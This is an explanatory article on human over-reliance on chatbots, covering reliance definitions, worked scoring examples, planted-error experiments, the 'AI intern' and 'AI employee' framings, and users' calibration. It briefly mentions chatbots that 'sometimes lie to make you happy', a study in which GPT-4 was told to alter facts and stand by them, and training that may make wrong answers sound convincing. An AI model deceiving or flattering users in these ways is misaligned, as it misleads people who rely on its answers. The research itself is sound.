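# Over-reliance on chatbots used as assistants: felt gains, measured results and ways to get users to check

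## What over-reliance on a chatbot is

Over-reliance on a chatbot means accepting its answer when the answer is wrong. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. People now use these chatbots as general assistants for writing, research, planning and advice. Suppose a worker pastes a long sales report into a chatbot and asks for a one-page summary. The summary is mostly right, but it gives sales growth as 14% when the figure in the report is 4%. Because the summary reads well, she accepts it and forwards it to her manager, who may act on the wrong figure.

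Reliance is the user's act of accepting, changing or rejecting an answer. Whether the user did well depends on whether the answer was right, which gives four cases.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, but it can be more common. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to take a right answer from the AI, and they gave up a right answer of their own for a wrong one from the AI 1.7% of the time. The rate of switching to a wrong answer rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on it.

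The table simplifies real work, where a summary contains dozens of claims and a user can keep some and strike out others. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that with a chatbot the unit of reliance can be anything from a word to a whole topic. For the sales summary, the sensible unit is the single claim. The worker relied appropriately on most claims and over-relied on one. The definition also ignores effort, so a user who checks carefully but misses the error has still over-relied, while one who forwards a correct summary unread has not.

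*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and it also depends on workload, time pressure and self-confidence. A worker with ten minutes left, for example, may forward a summary she half doubts. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425. That leaves about four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained, so people's stated distrust of chatbots is weak evidence that they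 check the answers.

### From autopilots to chatbots

The vocabulary predates chatbots and comes from research on aircraft, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse meant over-reliance, disuse meant neglecting or underusing automation, commonly after too many false alarms, and abuse meant automating a job without regard for the people who must work alongside the machine. Lee and See gave examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

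Lee and See recommended calibration, a match between people's confidence in a system and what it can do, rather than more or less trust in general. They also wanted trust to be specific, so that it follows the abilities of each function and shifts as conditions change. A ship's officer might manage that with one navigation system, but it is much harder with a chatbot.

One reason is that a chatbot covers any subject. The same window will produce a recipe or a contract clause, and nothing on the screen shows where its competence ends. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this breadth can make a chatbot seem competent at everything. Its answers are also fluent whether they are right or wrong, so the reader loses a clue that a colleague's clumsy or hesitant writing might have given. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, called it plausible that this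 fluency increases over-reliance but found no study that had tested the idea directly.

A chatbot also has no fixed error rate that users can learn, as they might learn over the years roughly how often a smoke alarm goes off over burnt toast. The rate varies with the subject and the wording of the question, and it changes when the company replaces the model. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people struggle to generalise from a model's successes and failures in one field to its performance in another.

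Some questions have no right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, which the two-by-two table therefore cannot classify. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest defining over-reliance in such cases as relying on the chatbot and failing to get the outcome one wanted. That seems workable for a writing task but less so for a career decision, since good advice sometimes turns out badly. The two-by-two table is reliable only where someone can establish the right answer, as with the sales figure.

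### What over-reliance is not

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over contrary evidence. It is one possible cause of over-reliance, which is an act rather than a tendency. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring algorithms, quotes a standard definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, and an omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. It would be an omission error if the summary had left out a warning about a lost customer and the worker never raised it.

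The worker in the opening case may not have had automation bias, because if she never read the report, she was not weighing the summary against anything. Some apparent deference to machines may also just be how people ordinarily take advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, but some believed it came from an AI system and others believed it came from a human expert. The advice worsened both groups' diagnoses to a similar extent.

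Cognitive offloading means handing a limited mental task to a tool while still directing the reasoning, as when someone uses a calculator to work out a percentage. It leads to over-reliance only when the result is wrong and the user accepts it. The researchers Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny, in which case the user gives up the reasoning as well.

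Over-reliance is separate from heavy use. Someone who uses a chatbot once a year over-relies on it if they forward a wrong figure, while a person who asks a reliable assistant fifty questions a day and accepts fifty right answers does not. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed normal rate of acceptance, so they usually define over-reliance by whether the advice was correct. Frequent use may still do harm if people stop practising skills they need. Ibrahim and colleagues call that long-run pattern over-dependence, and either problem can occur without the other.

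### Less over-reliance, worse results

A user who over-relies less on a chatbot can still do worse work. Suppose a chatbot is right on 80 of 100 questions. Ana accepts every answer and scores 80. Ben checks the answers. He catches 10 of the 20 wrong ones and corrects 6 of those, but he also replaces 8 right answers with wrong ones, so he scores 78.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 20 | 10 |
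| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0 | 6 |
| Final score | 80 | 78 |

Ben over-relies half as often as Ana but scores lower. He judges the chatbot's answers fairly well, rejecting half of the wrong ones and only a tenth of the right ones. But right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so even this low rate of needless rejection loses him 8 right answers. He also rejects 10 wrong answers but corrects only 6 of them, because spotting an error is easier than knowing the answer. A user's final score is the chatbot's score, minus the right answers the user replaces with wrong ones, plus the wrong answers the user corrects, which for Ben is 80 − 8 + 6 = 78.

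The same habits would raise Ben's score with a weaker chatbot. He spoils 10% of right answers and repairs 30% of wrong ones, so his changes have no net effect when the chatbot is right 75% of the time. If it were right on 50% of the questions, he would average 60 against Ana's 50. If it were right on 95%, he would average 87 against her 95. As chatbots improve, users have to check more accurately to avoid lowering their scores.

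The type of question matters too. On yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so Ben would score 82. Schoeffer and colleagues base their formal account on two-way decisions like these, which they say are the type researchers study most often. Results from such tasks probably make checking look more rewarding than it is for the open questions people ask chatbots.

The overall rate of acceptance is also a poor measure of how good people's decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow.

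*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the reverse of Ben's case, an experiment in which written explanations improved results without reducing over-reliance. Adding the explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results improved because participants accepted more of the right advice. Reducing over-reliance and improving results are therefore different aims, and a measure can achieve either one without the other.

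The usual definitions also give an awkward result for Ben. He does worse than the chatbot alone, which suggests that he should have relied on it more. But the table shows that he accepted 10 wrong answers and rejected only 8 right ones, so the definitions classify him as over-reliant. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identified this conflict in published experiments.

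Guo and colleagues measure how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, and compare that with an ideal reasoner who has the same information. R is the ideal reasoner's expected score, R<sub>m</sub> is its expected score if it must side with the AI exactly as often as the person does, and B is the person's score. R − R<sub>m</sub> is the loss from choosing to rely on the AI too often or too rarely overall, and R<sub>m</sub> − B is the loss from picking the wrong occasions to do so. The researchers put both losses on a common scale by dividing them by the most that combining human and AI could add over the better of the two alone.

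A chatbot gives 80 right answers, and Ben accepts 82 of its answers. Loosely speaking, he accepts about the right number, but his problem is which ones he accepts, so telling him the chatbot's accuracy would probably not help him much.

### How researchers study it

In a planted-error experiment, researchers show people known mistakes and count how many get through. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports one that closely resembles the sales summary case. The researchers gave 77 participants a chatbot based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. One task was to summarise a 700-word scientific article in 15 minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to alter eleven facts, for example by saying that sneezing flushes out cells instead of particulates, and to stand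 by the errors if a participant objected. Each participant's over-reliance score was the share of the errors left in the finished summary.

Because the researchers know where every error is, they can see which errors each participant accepted and link this to the participant's behaviour. In a trip-planning task, Liu and colleagues found that participants in the high over-reliance groups typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those in the low groups did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.

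This design cannot show how often over-reliance happens in normal use, because the researchers chose the number of errors themselves. The set-up can also make participants more likely to accept the chatbot's answers. Liu and colleagues set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot's help, and warned that pay might fall for anyone who did not use it or did not take the work seriously. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Sánchez similarly cautions that 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, far more than with systems in clinical use, and that the readers had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

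Rates from different experiments are also hard to compare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that counted over-reliance in different ways. Ten used something like the two-by-two table, and another ten counted only cases where the AI's advice conflicted with the person's first answer. Suppose a person starts with a wrong answer, the AI gives the same one and the person keeps it. This is over-reliance under the first method, but the second excludes it because the advice matched the person's first answer. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI system.

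To measure how access to a chatbot affects people's work, researchers randomly choose who may use it and then compare the groups' finished work. A difference too large to be put down to chance is an effect of access. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

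The trial is good evidence that access to that model, used in that way, did not bring a large improvement, but it does not show why. Physicians who score far below the tool they are using seem to rely on it too little rather than too much, and Goh and colleagues proposed that some had dismissed correct suggestions. They also proposed poor prompting and attachment to a first guess as explanations, but the trial tested none of the three.

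Self-report, through surveys and interviews, is the cheapest method and the only direct way to learn what users believe they are doing and why. Researchers use it to measure felt productivity, which is how much faster or better people think the assistant makes them. This may differ from timed results. Self-report is weak evidence of behaviour, especially behaviour people would rather not admit to.

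*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) notes that large surveys found little or no change after ChatGPT's release in how many high-school students reported using AI dishonestly. The paper also examines 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Over eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems, which can be pasted into a chatbot, fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems, which are harder to paste. The surveys asked about cheating and the logs recorded time, so they don't measure the same thing. But on a related placement test, response times to word problems also fell relative to graph problems when students were unsupervised, and did not when they were supervised. This difference is difficult to explain unless students were using chatbots.

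## Thinking of a chatbot as an intern or employee

People often advise chatbot users to treat the chatbot as an intern, a junior helper whose work is useful but needs checking. Following this advice could reduce over-reliance, because few supervisors would forward an intern's summary of a sales report unread. Whether the advice works depends on how closely a chatbot resembles an intern, and on whether giving it a human job title makes people check its work more or less.

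Companies now go further and describe AI agents as colleagues. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can take actions as well as return text, and that works in a loop until it reaches a goal. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, notes that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released tools for managing teams of agents in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG in which 76% of executives said they saw agentic AI more as a coworker than a tool.

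### Mollick's intern

In 2023, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick compared chatbots to interns in *On-boarding your AI Intern*, a post in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He said they are free, work extremely fast and "sometimes lie to make you happy". He advised readers to try the AI on every part of their job that company policy, ethics and privacy allowed, and guessed that they would need at least five to ten hours of real work to learn what it could do.

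Mollick also asked readers to sort their tasks into four groups. They would do some tasks alone. They would delegate others to the AI and review the results. In "centaur" tasks, named after the half-human, half-horse creature, they would pass the work back and forth with the AI. They would automate the last group and not check the results. He expected this group to be very small because the AI of the time made too many mistakes.

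In November 2024 Mollick revised the advice, in a passage that Simon Willison quotes on his blog (2024). He wrote that the intern comparison made people use AI in very constrained ways. Leading models such as Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, in his view, were probably much better than any intern his readers would hire, but also weirder. He proposed thinking of the AI as an endlessly patient new coworker who forgets everything between conversations and comes highly recommended, but whose real abilities are unclear.

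Thinking of a chatbot as a highly recommended coworker instead of an intern addresses under-reliance, since someone who thinks of it as an intern may never give it a hard task. The change may do less to prevent over-reliance. People check an intern's work because interns are inexperienced, and they are more likely to trust a highly recommended coworker's work without checking it.

### How well a chatbot fits the comparison

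As a way to prevent over-reliance, the intern comparison depends on four premises:

1. A supervisor checks an intern's work.
2. A supervisor can learn an intern's weak spots.
3. An intern improves with feedback.
4. The supervisor stays responsible for the result.

Supervisors can check an intern's work partly because they usually know the job better than the intern, but chatbot users often don't know the task better than the chatbot. Mollick, for example, says in his post that he often asked the AI for Python programs and used whatever code it gave him, because he did not know Python. When a chatbot is better than its user at a task, the user's corrections can make the work worse, as Ben's did in the example above.

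Checking also finds fewer errors as chatbots improve. Suppose checking a document takes ten minutes and catches any error. If one document in five contains an error, the user finds one for every 50 minutes of checking, on average. If one in a hundred does, finding one takes almost 17 hours. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that AI tools tend to fail rarely but unpredictably, and that the more reliable the tools become, the more it may cost employers to motivate people to oversee them properly.

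People may check less without being careless or biased. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who rationally weighs the effort of checking against its benefits. In the model, a tiny difference in the ability to verify answers can lead one worker to check and another to stop. The worker who stops can then become less valuable to the employer, even though the AI has become more accurate.

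Learning a chatbot's weak spots is harder than learning an intern's. An intern who can draft a contract can probably also count its clauses, so a supervisor can infer a lot from a few weeks of work. A chatbot's uneven abilities make such inferences unreliable. Mollick also warned that a chatbot's own account of what it could do for a user might be naive or factually wrong.

A user who does learn where a chatbot fails may keep relying on that knowledge after it is out of date. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI with uneven abilities, considers workers who respond to errors by keeping to tasks they think are safe. Because they stop trying the other tasks, they may not discover that a newer chatbot can do them. This makes Mollick's complaint about the intern comparison more precise.

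Feedback works within a single conversation. Mollick told readers to point out mistakes and ask for something better, and noted that the AI never gets discouraged, so they could ask for fifty slogans instead of one. But an intern who learns in the first week that the finance team rounds to one decimal place should still know it in the second, while a chatbot by default starts each conversation without that correction. For this reason, Mollick later compared it to a forgetful coworker. Companies have since added memory features to some chatbots that can store a preference like this one. These features help less with mistakes in general, because users can only correct the errors they notice.

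The premise about responsibility is formally true. In *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), Matthew Kropp, a senior partner at BCG, points out that nobody can hire, fire or review the performance of an AI, so a person has to answer for its work. But that person still has a reason to delegate too much. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a worker considers both the effort saved by delegating and the employer's resulting gain or loss. The employer wants the worker to delegate only when it doesn't cause a loss, but the worker delegates whenever the loss is no greater than the value of the saved effort. If errors make delegation a $20 loss for the employer and the saved effort is worth $30 to the worker, the worker delegates.

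Users may also feel less responsible than they are. Emma Wiles, a professor at Boston University, told HCAMag in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet think of it as their own, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe that Steve had made it. Something similar already happens with agents. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one organisation named its agent Kevin, and when something goes wrong, staff ask why Kevin made a mistake.

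Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between who people feel is responsible and whom an employer can hold responsible. If a user assigns part of the blame to a chatbot, nobody faces consequences for that part, whereas a human intern could.

### Experiments with labels

In their conceptual review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that once people see a language model as an assistant or companion, they readily bring human social expectations to it. Researchers have also tested the effect of changing only how a model is described.

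Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 260 people to plan a holiday with a conversational agent. They varied the metaphor that introduced the agent to suggest different levels of warmth and competence. A toddler, for example, is warm but not very competent, while a shrewd executive is competent but not very warm. A hidden person, who did not know which metaphor the participant had seen, typed the agent's replies.

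Participants found the agent more usable, and were more willing to adopt it and cooperate with it, when the metaphor suggested low competence. The researchers attribute this to people judging the help against what they had been led to expect. In a separate study, metaphors suggesting high competence made people more eager to try a system. People might therefore rate a chatbot higher after using it if it was described as an "intern" rather than an "expert". But the first experiment measured opinions of the agent, and users with a good opinion of a chatbot may check its answers less. Because a person played the agent, the result doesn't depend on an outdated model, although people's expectations of AI have presumably changed since 2020.

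Wiles and colleagues studied checking directly. In January 2026 they surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. Some 31% said their organisation's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. About a week later, 857 of the respondents took part in an experiment, and the researchers kept the 813 who passed an attention check.

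Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. Managers in the same field received the same documents, but the researchers varied what they were told about who had drafted them. Some read that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, some that they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and some that they came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

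Across the whole sample, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The researchers then split the managers by whether their organisations list AI agents on a chart. The table gives the results under the "AI tool" label and the estimated change under the "AI employee" label, in percentage points except for the review score.

| | AI agents on chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | No AI agents on chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
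|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found (recall) | 37% | −7.1 | 42% | +1.5 |
| Flags that marked a real error (precision) | 70% | −7.7 | 71% | −1.2 |
| Review score (F1) | 0.44 | −0.069 | 0.49 | +0.015 |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | 50% | +22.1 | 45% | −3.1 |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | 51% | −9.3 | 62% | +0.5 |
| Responsibility managers gave the AI | 19% | +8.4 | 12% | +1.7 |

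The review score combines the first two rows for each manager: F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Managers who flag everything or almost nothing score poorly. A drop of 0.069 from 0.44 is 16%, which Wiles and colleagues report as the reduction in error catching.

*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues on the same study, instead reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors. This is probably the fall in recall for the same group of managers, which was 7.1 points from 37%, or about 19%. A different version of the analysis could account for the small gap. The article's figures for shifts in responsibility, 9 points and 8 points, also match the table's figures for organisations with AI agents on a chart. The 18% can't describe all the managers, because recall fell by less than half a point across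 the whole sample.

Press reports by O'Donnell and Rogelberg leave out this condition and describe the drop in error catching as though it applied to managers in general. Rogelberg also reports that participants who received the AI employee's work were more worried about being replaced, but Wiles and colleagues found no such effect in the experiment. In their survey, however, managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate or employee were more concerned about job security.

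### Who takes the blame

Managers whose organisations put AI agents on the organisation chart gave themselves 51% of the responsibility for the documents under the "AI tool" label and about 42% under the "AI employee" label. They assigned most of the difference to the AI. These shifts are less certain than the fall in review scores, because the gap between the two groups of managers passed only a loose test of statistical significance.

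Across the whole sample, managers who believed that a human, Alex, had drafted the documents gave their team 35% of the responsibility, compared with 21% under the "AI tool" label, but kept almost as much for themselves. They were also 8 points more willing to coach the drafter, while the "AI employee" label had no clear effect on willingness to coach. Managers therefore did not treat the AI employee like a junior colleague, although the intern comparison is meant to encourage people to do so.

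A human name did not lead to careful checking in general either. Krass writes that managers were most careful when they thought a person had done the work, but across the whole sample, review scores were almost identical under the human and "AI tool" labels, and managers found only about 41% of the planted errors under each. The time limit explains some of this, since not everyone would have finished five documents in 20 minutes. Even so, it seems optimistic to assume that supervisors will check work carefully, whether it comes from a junior colleague or a chatbot.

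The rise in requests for further review is harder to interpret. When asking was free, about 98% of managers in the "AI tool" group asked, so the researchers added stakes. Managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had found more than half. In organisations that list AI agents on an organisation chart, the share of managers who asked then rose from 50% to 72% under the "AI employee" label. Wiles told HCAMag that managers were "kicking it down the road" because they no longer saw the work as their job.

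But by the experiment's own rule, many of these managers were right to ask for further review. They had found only about 30% of the errors on average, so another reviewer would have had plenty left to find. Managers checked less well with the label, but the share who made the correct choice about further review rose by about 17 points. The drawback for an employer is that someone else still has to spend time on the document.

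### Whether the label matters by itself

The comparison by organisation chart may not have been in the original plan. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the main outcomes but does not mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. Researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some differences by chance. However, Wiles and colleagues asked about organisation charts before the experiment, so the labels could not have influenced the answers. They also had reason to expect a difference, because managers are more likely to take the idea of an AI employee seriously if their employer already does.

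The estimates are imprecise too. Wiles and colleagues do not say how many managers were in organisations with AI agents on a chart. If the survey's 23% held for the experiment, there were about 190, or just over 60 per label. The label's effect on the review score was 0.084 worse for these managers than for the others, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate.

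The descriptions also differed in more than job title. Finance managers in the "AI tool" group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. Those in the "AI employee" group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier and had drafted the documents. Six months on the team might suggest a good record, and people may check their own drafts differently from someone else's. Alex, the human employee, had also been on the team for six months, and review scores did not fall for his drafts, so time on the team is less likely to explain the result. However, managers may interpret six months of service differently when the employee is an AI.

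The evidence is firmer for managers in organisations without AI agents on their organisation chart. Their review scores were slightly higher with the "AI employee" label, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. Reading a job title once probably has little effect on people's checking when nothing in their working lives supports the title. Someone who privately thinks of a chatbot as an intern is closer to these managers than to those whose employer has given an agent a formal role. The comparison is loose, since the experiment lasted 20 minutes and did not use the word "intern".

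The label seems to matter in organisations that act on it by listing AI agents on their organisation charts, but the experiment can't show that the charts are the cause. Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, while organisations chose whether to list AI agents. Those that did were larger, and their managers used AI more. The researchers found that company size, daily AI use and working in the technology industry did not produce the same pattern. Seniority is another possible explanation. In organisations that listed AI agents, 43% of respondents were managers rather than directors or executives, compared with 30% elsewhere, and more junior staff may be more willing to ask for another opinion.

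In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) argues that organisations should treat agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluations. Fuller expects this to help leaders decide which work to give to people and which to machines. This position is fairly close to that of Kropp and colleagues, although it sounds like the opposite. Fuller wants humans to stay responsible for oversight, and Kropp told Rogelberg that organisations can name their agents and put them on the org chart if they manage the effect on staff. Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. Her experiment did not compare agents with and without an owner, so it is unknown whether having one would lead managers to catch more errors.

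## Telling right answers from wrong ones

Most people can't check everything a chatbot gives them, so they have to choose which answers to check. To choose well, they need to tell from the answer itself whether it is likely to be right. Researchers divide this ability into two parts, and a person can be good at one and bad at the other. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, and discrimination is being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

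### How to measure calibration and discrimination

Suppose a user reads 100 answers from a chatbot and estimates how likely each one is to be right.

| Her confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 70% | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

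ECE = Σ (n<sub>m</sub> ÷ N) × |confidence<sub>m</sub> − accuracy<sub>m</sub>|

Here N is the number of answers and n<sub>m</sub> is the number in group m. The user's gaps are 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so her ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. A perfectly calibrated user would score 0. ECE measures the size of the gaps but not their direction, so we can't tell from the score alone that she is overconfident.

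The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that the user was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The user saw 55 right answers and 45 wrong ones, which make 2,475 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. She was more confident in the right answer in 750 pairs, more confident in the wrong one in 500, and equally confident in both in 1,225. Her AUC is (750 + 0.5 × 1,225) ÷ 2,475, or about 0.55.

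That is close to guessing and would not help her much in practice. If she has time to check 50 answers, her best choice is the 50 she rated at 70%, which contain 25 of the 45 errors. Checking 50 at random would find 22 or 23. If her AUC were 0.75 and she still sorted the answers into two equal groups, the group she checked would contain about 35 errors.

Her calibration is much easier to fix. Suppose a colleague tells her that the chatbot is right only 55% of the time, and she lowers her ratings from 90% to 60% and from 70% to 50%. Her ECE falls to zero, but her AUC is still 0.55 because she ranks the answers in the same order as before. At best, a general warning that chatbots make mistakes has the same effect. It may persuade people to check more, but it doesn't tell them which answers to check. Ben also had trouble telling which answers were right. He accepted about the right number, but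 often the wrong ones.

### How well users judge a chatbot's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared users' confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence. The researchers measured what they call model confidence using the probabilities a model assigns to possible next pieces of text. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probability of each answer letter. For trivia questions with short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and took the probability of "true". Chatbots don't normally show users these numbers.

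The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States for two experiments. In one, 122 participants each saw 40 questions, along with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation for each, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers told those with trivia questions not to look up the answers.

| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of users' confidence |
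|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are OpenAI models, and PaLM2 is from Google. The GPT-4o version used was GPT-4o mini, which is smaller and cheaper. Much stronger models have since overtaken all three.

Users who read the models' explanations were only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities were far from perfect, but they did this much better. Users were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they were overconfident. Users' ECE with GPT-3.5 was about 0.29, slightly worse than in the example above. People who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at judging the model's answers on it.

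The choice of questions probably made users look more overconfident than they would be in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to span high and low levels of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Anyone who expected a chatbot to be right most of the time would have been overconfident. The choice of questions matters less for the AUC results, since AUC compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend directly on how many there are of each.

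Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanation can sound sure when its probabilities are low, but they tested neither. First, companies train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so the training may favour answers that are more convincing than they should be. Second, a model writes its explanation after its answer, and each new word has to fit the words before it, so the explanation may argue for the answer even when the answer is wrong.

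### Length and fluency

In the other experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave 179 participants explanations in nine versions, combining three levels of stated confidence with three lengths. Typical GPT-3.5 explanations were 115 words in the long version and 34 in the short one. The shortest version had about nine words, giving only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

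Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence. The researchers' analysis favoured the conclusion that these scores did not really differ.

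Both figures are lower than in the experiment with ordinary explanations. This may be because the researchers told the models how sure to sound, regardless of their actual confidence. A participant who took "I am sure" seriously would often have been misled.

Most participants also lacked expert knowledge of the subjects. Length may mislead experts less, because a long explanation gives them more claims to check, and a mistake in one of them could expose a wrong answer. For everyone else, length is not a sign that an answer is right.

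Fluency might have a similar effect, although Steyvers and colleagues did not vary it. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a human-like mind in coherent and responsive text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Until recently, only people could produce such text, so readers have good reason to associate it with understanding. Freire and colleagues argue that knowing a chatbot is a program may not prevent this impression, and that better performance could strengthen it. This is a reason to expect fluent wrong answers to persuade readers, but Freire and colleagues did not test whether they do.

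### Telling users when the chatbot is unsure

People are less confident in a chatbot's answer when it expresses doubt. For all three models in the experiment with nine versions, participants were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", more confident in those with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those with "I am sure". Stated confidence could therefore help users tell right answers from wrong ones if it matched the model's real confidence.

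Steyvers and colleagues used their existing data to estimate how much it would help to match the wording of answers to the model's confidence. They set two cut-offs for confidence. Answers below the lower one should come with "not sure", those above the higher one with "sure", and the rest with "somewhat sure". The researchers then kept only the trials in which participants had happened to see the wording that this rule would have chosen. Each question appeared about equally often with each wording, so roughly a third of the trials would have remained.

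In these trials, users' calibration and discrimination were both closer to the model's than they were with ordinary explanations. The result is reasonable evidence about how people react to a single answer, because participants did not choose which wording they saw. But no participant used a chatbot whose statements of confidence were consistently meaningful. Over several weeks, users of such a chatbot might learn to take "I am not sure" seriously, or might see it so often that they stop noticing it.

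In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves after seeing the model's answer. Matching the wording to the model's confidence made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it did not raise their own scores. Most could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know which of the other three was right.

The full set of multiple-choice results shows the same problem. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The models were right on about half of all questions, so participants did tend to reject answers that were more likely to be wrong, but their own answers were right even less often. Being six percentage points less accurate on 18% of the questions lowers the overall score by about one point, which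 roughly explains why participants scored 51% to GPT-3.5's 52%, and 45% to PaLM2's 47%.

People at work can often check a doubtful answer instead of just picking another option. If the chatbot in the sales example had marked the growth figure as uncertain, the worker could have looked the figure up in the report. The finding that accuracy did not improve therefore applies best to people who have no other source.

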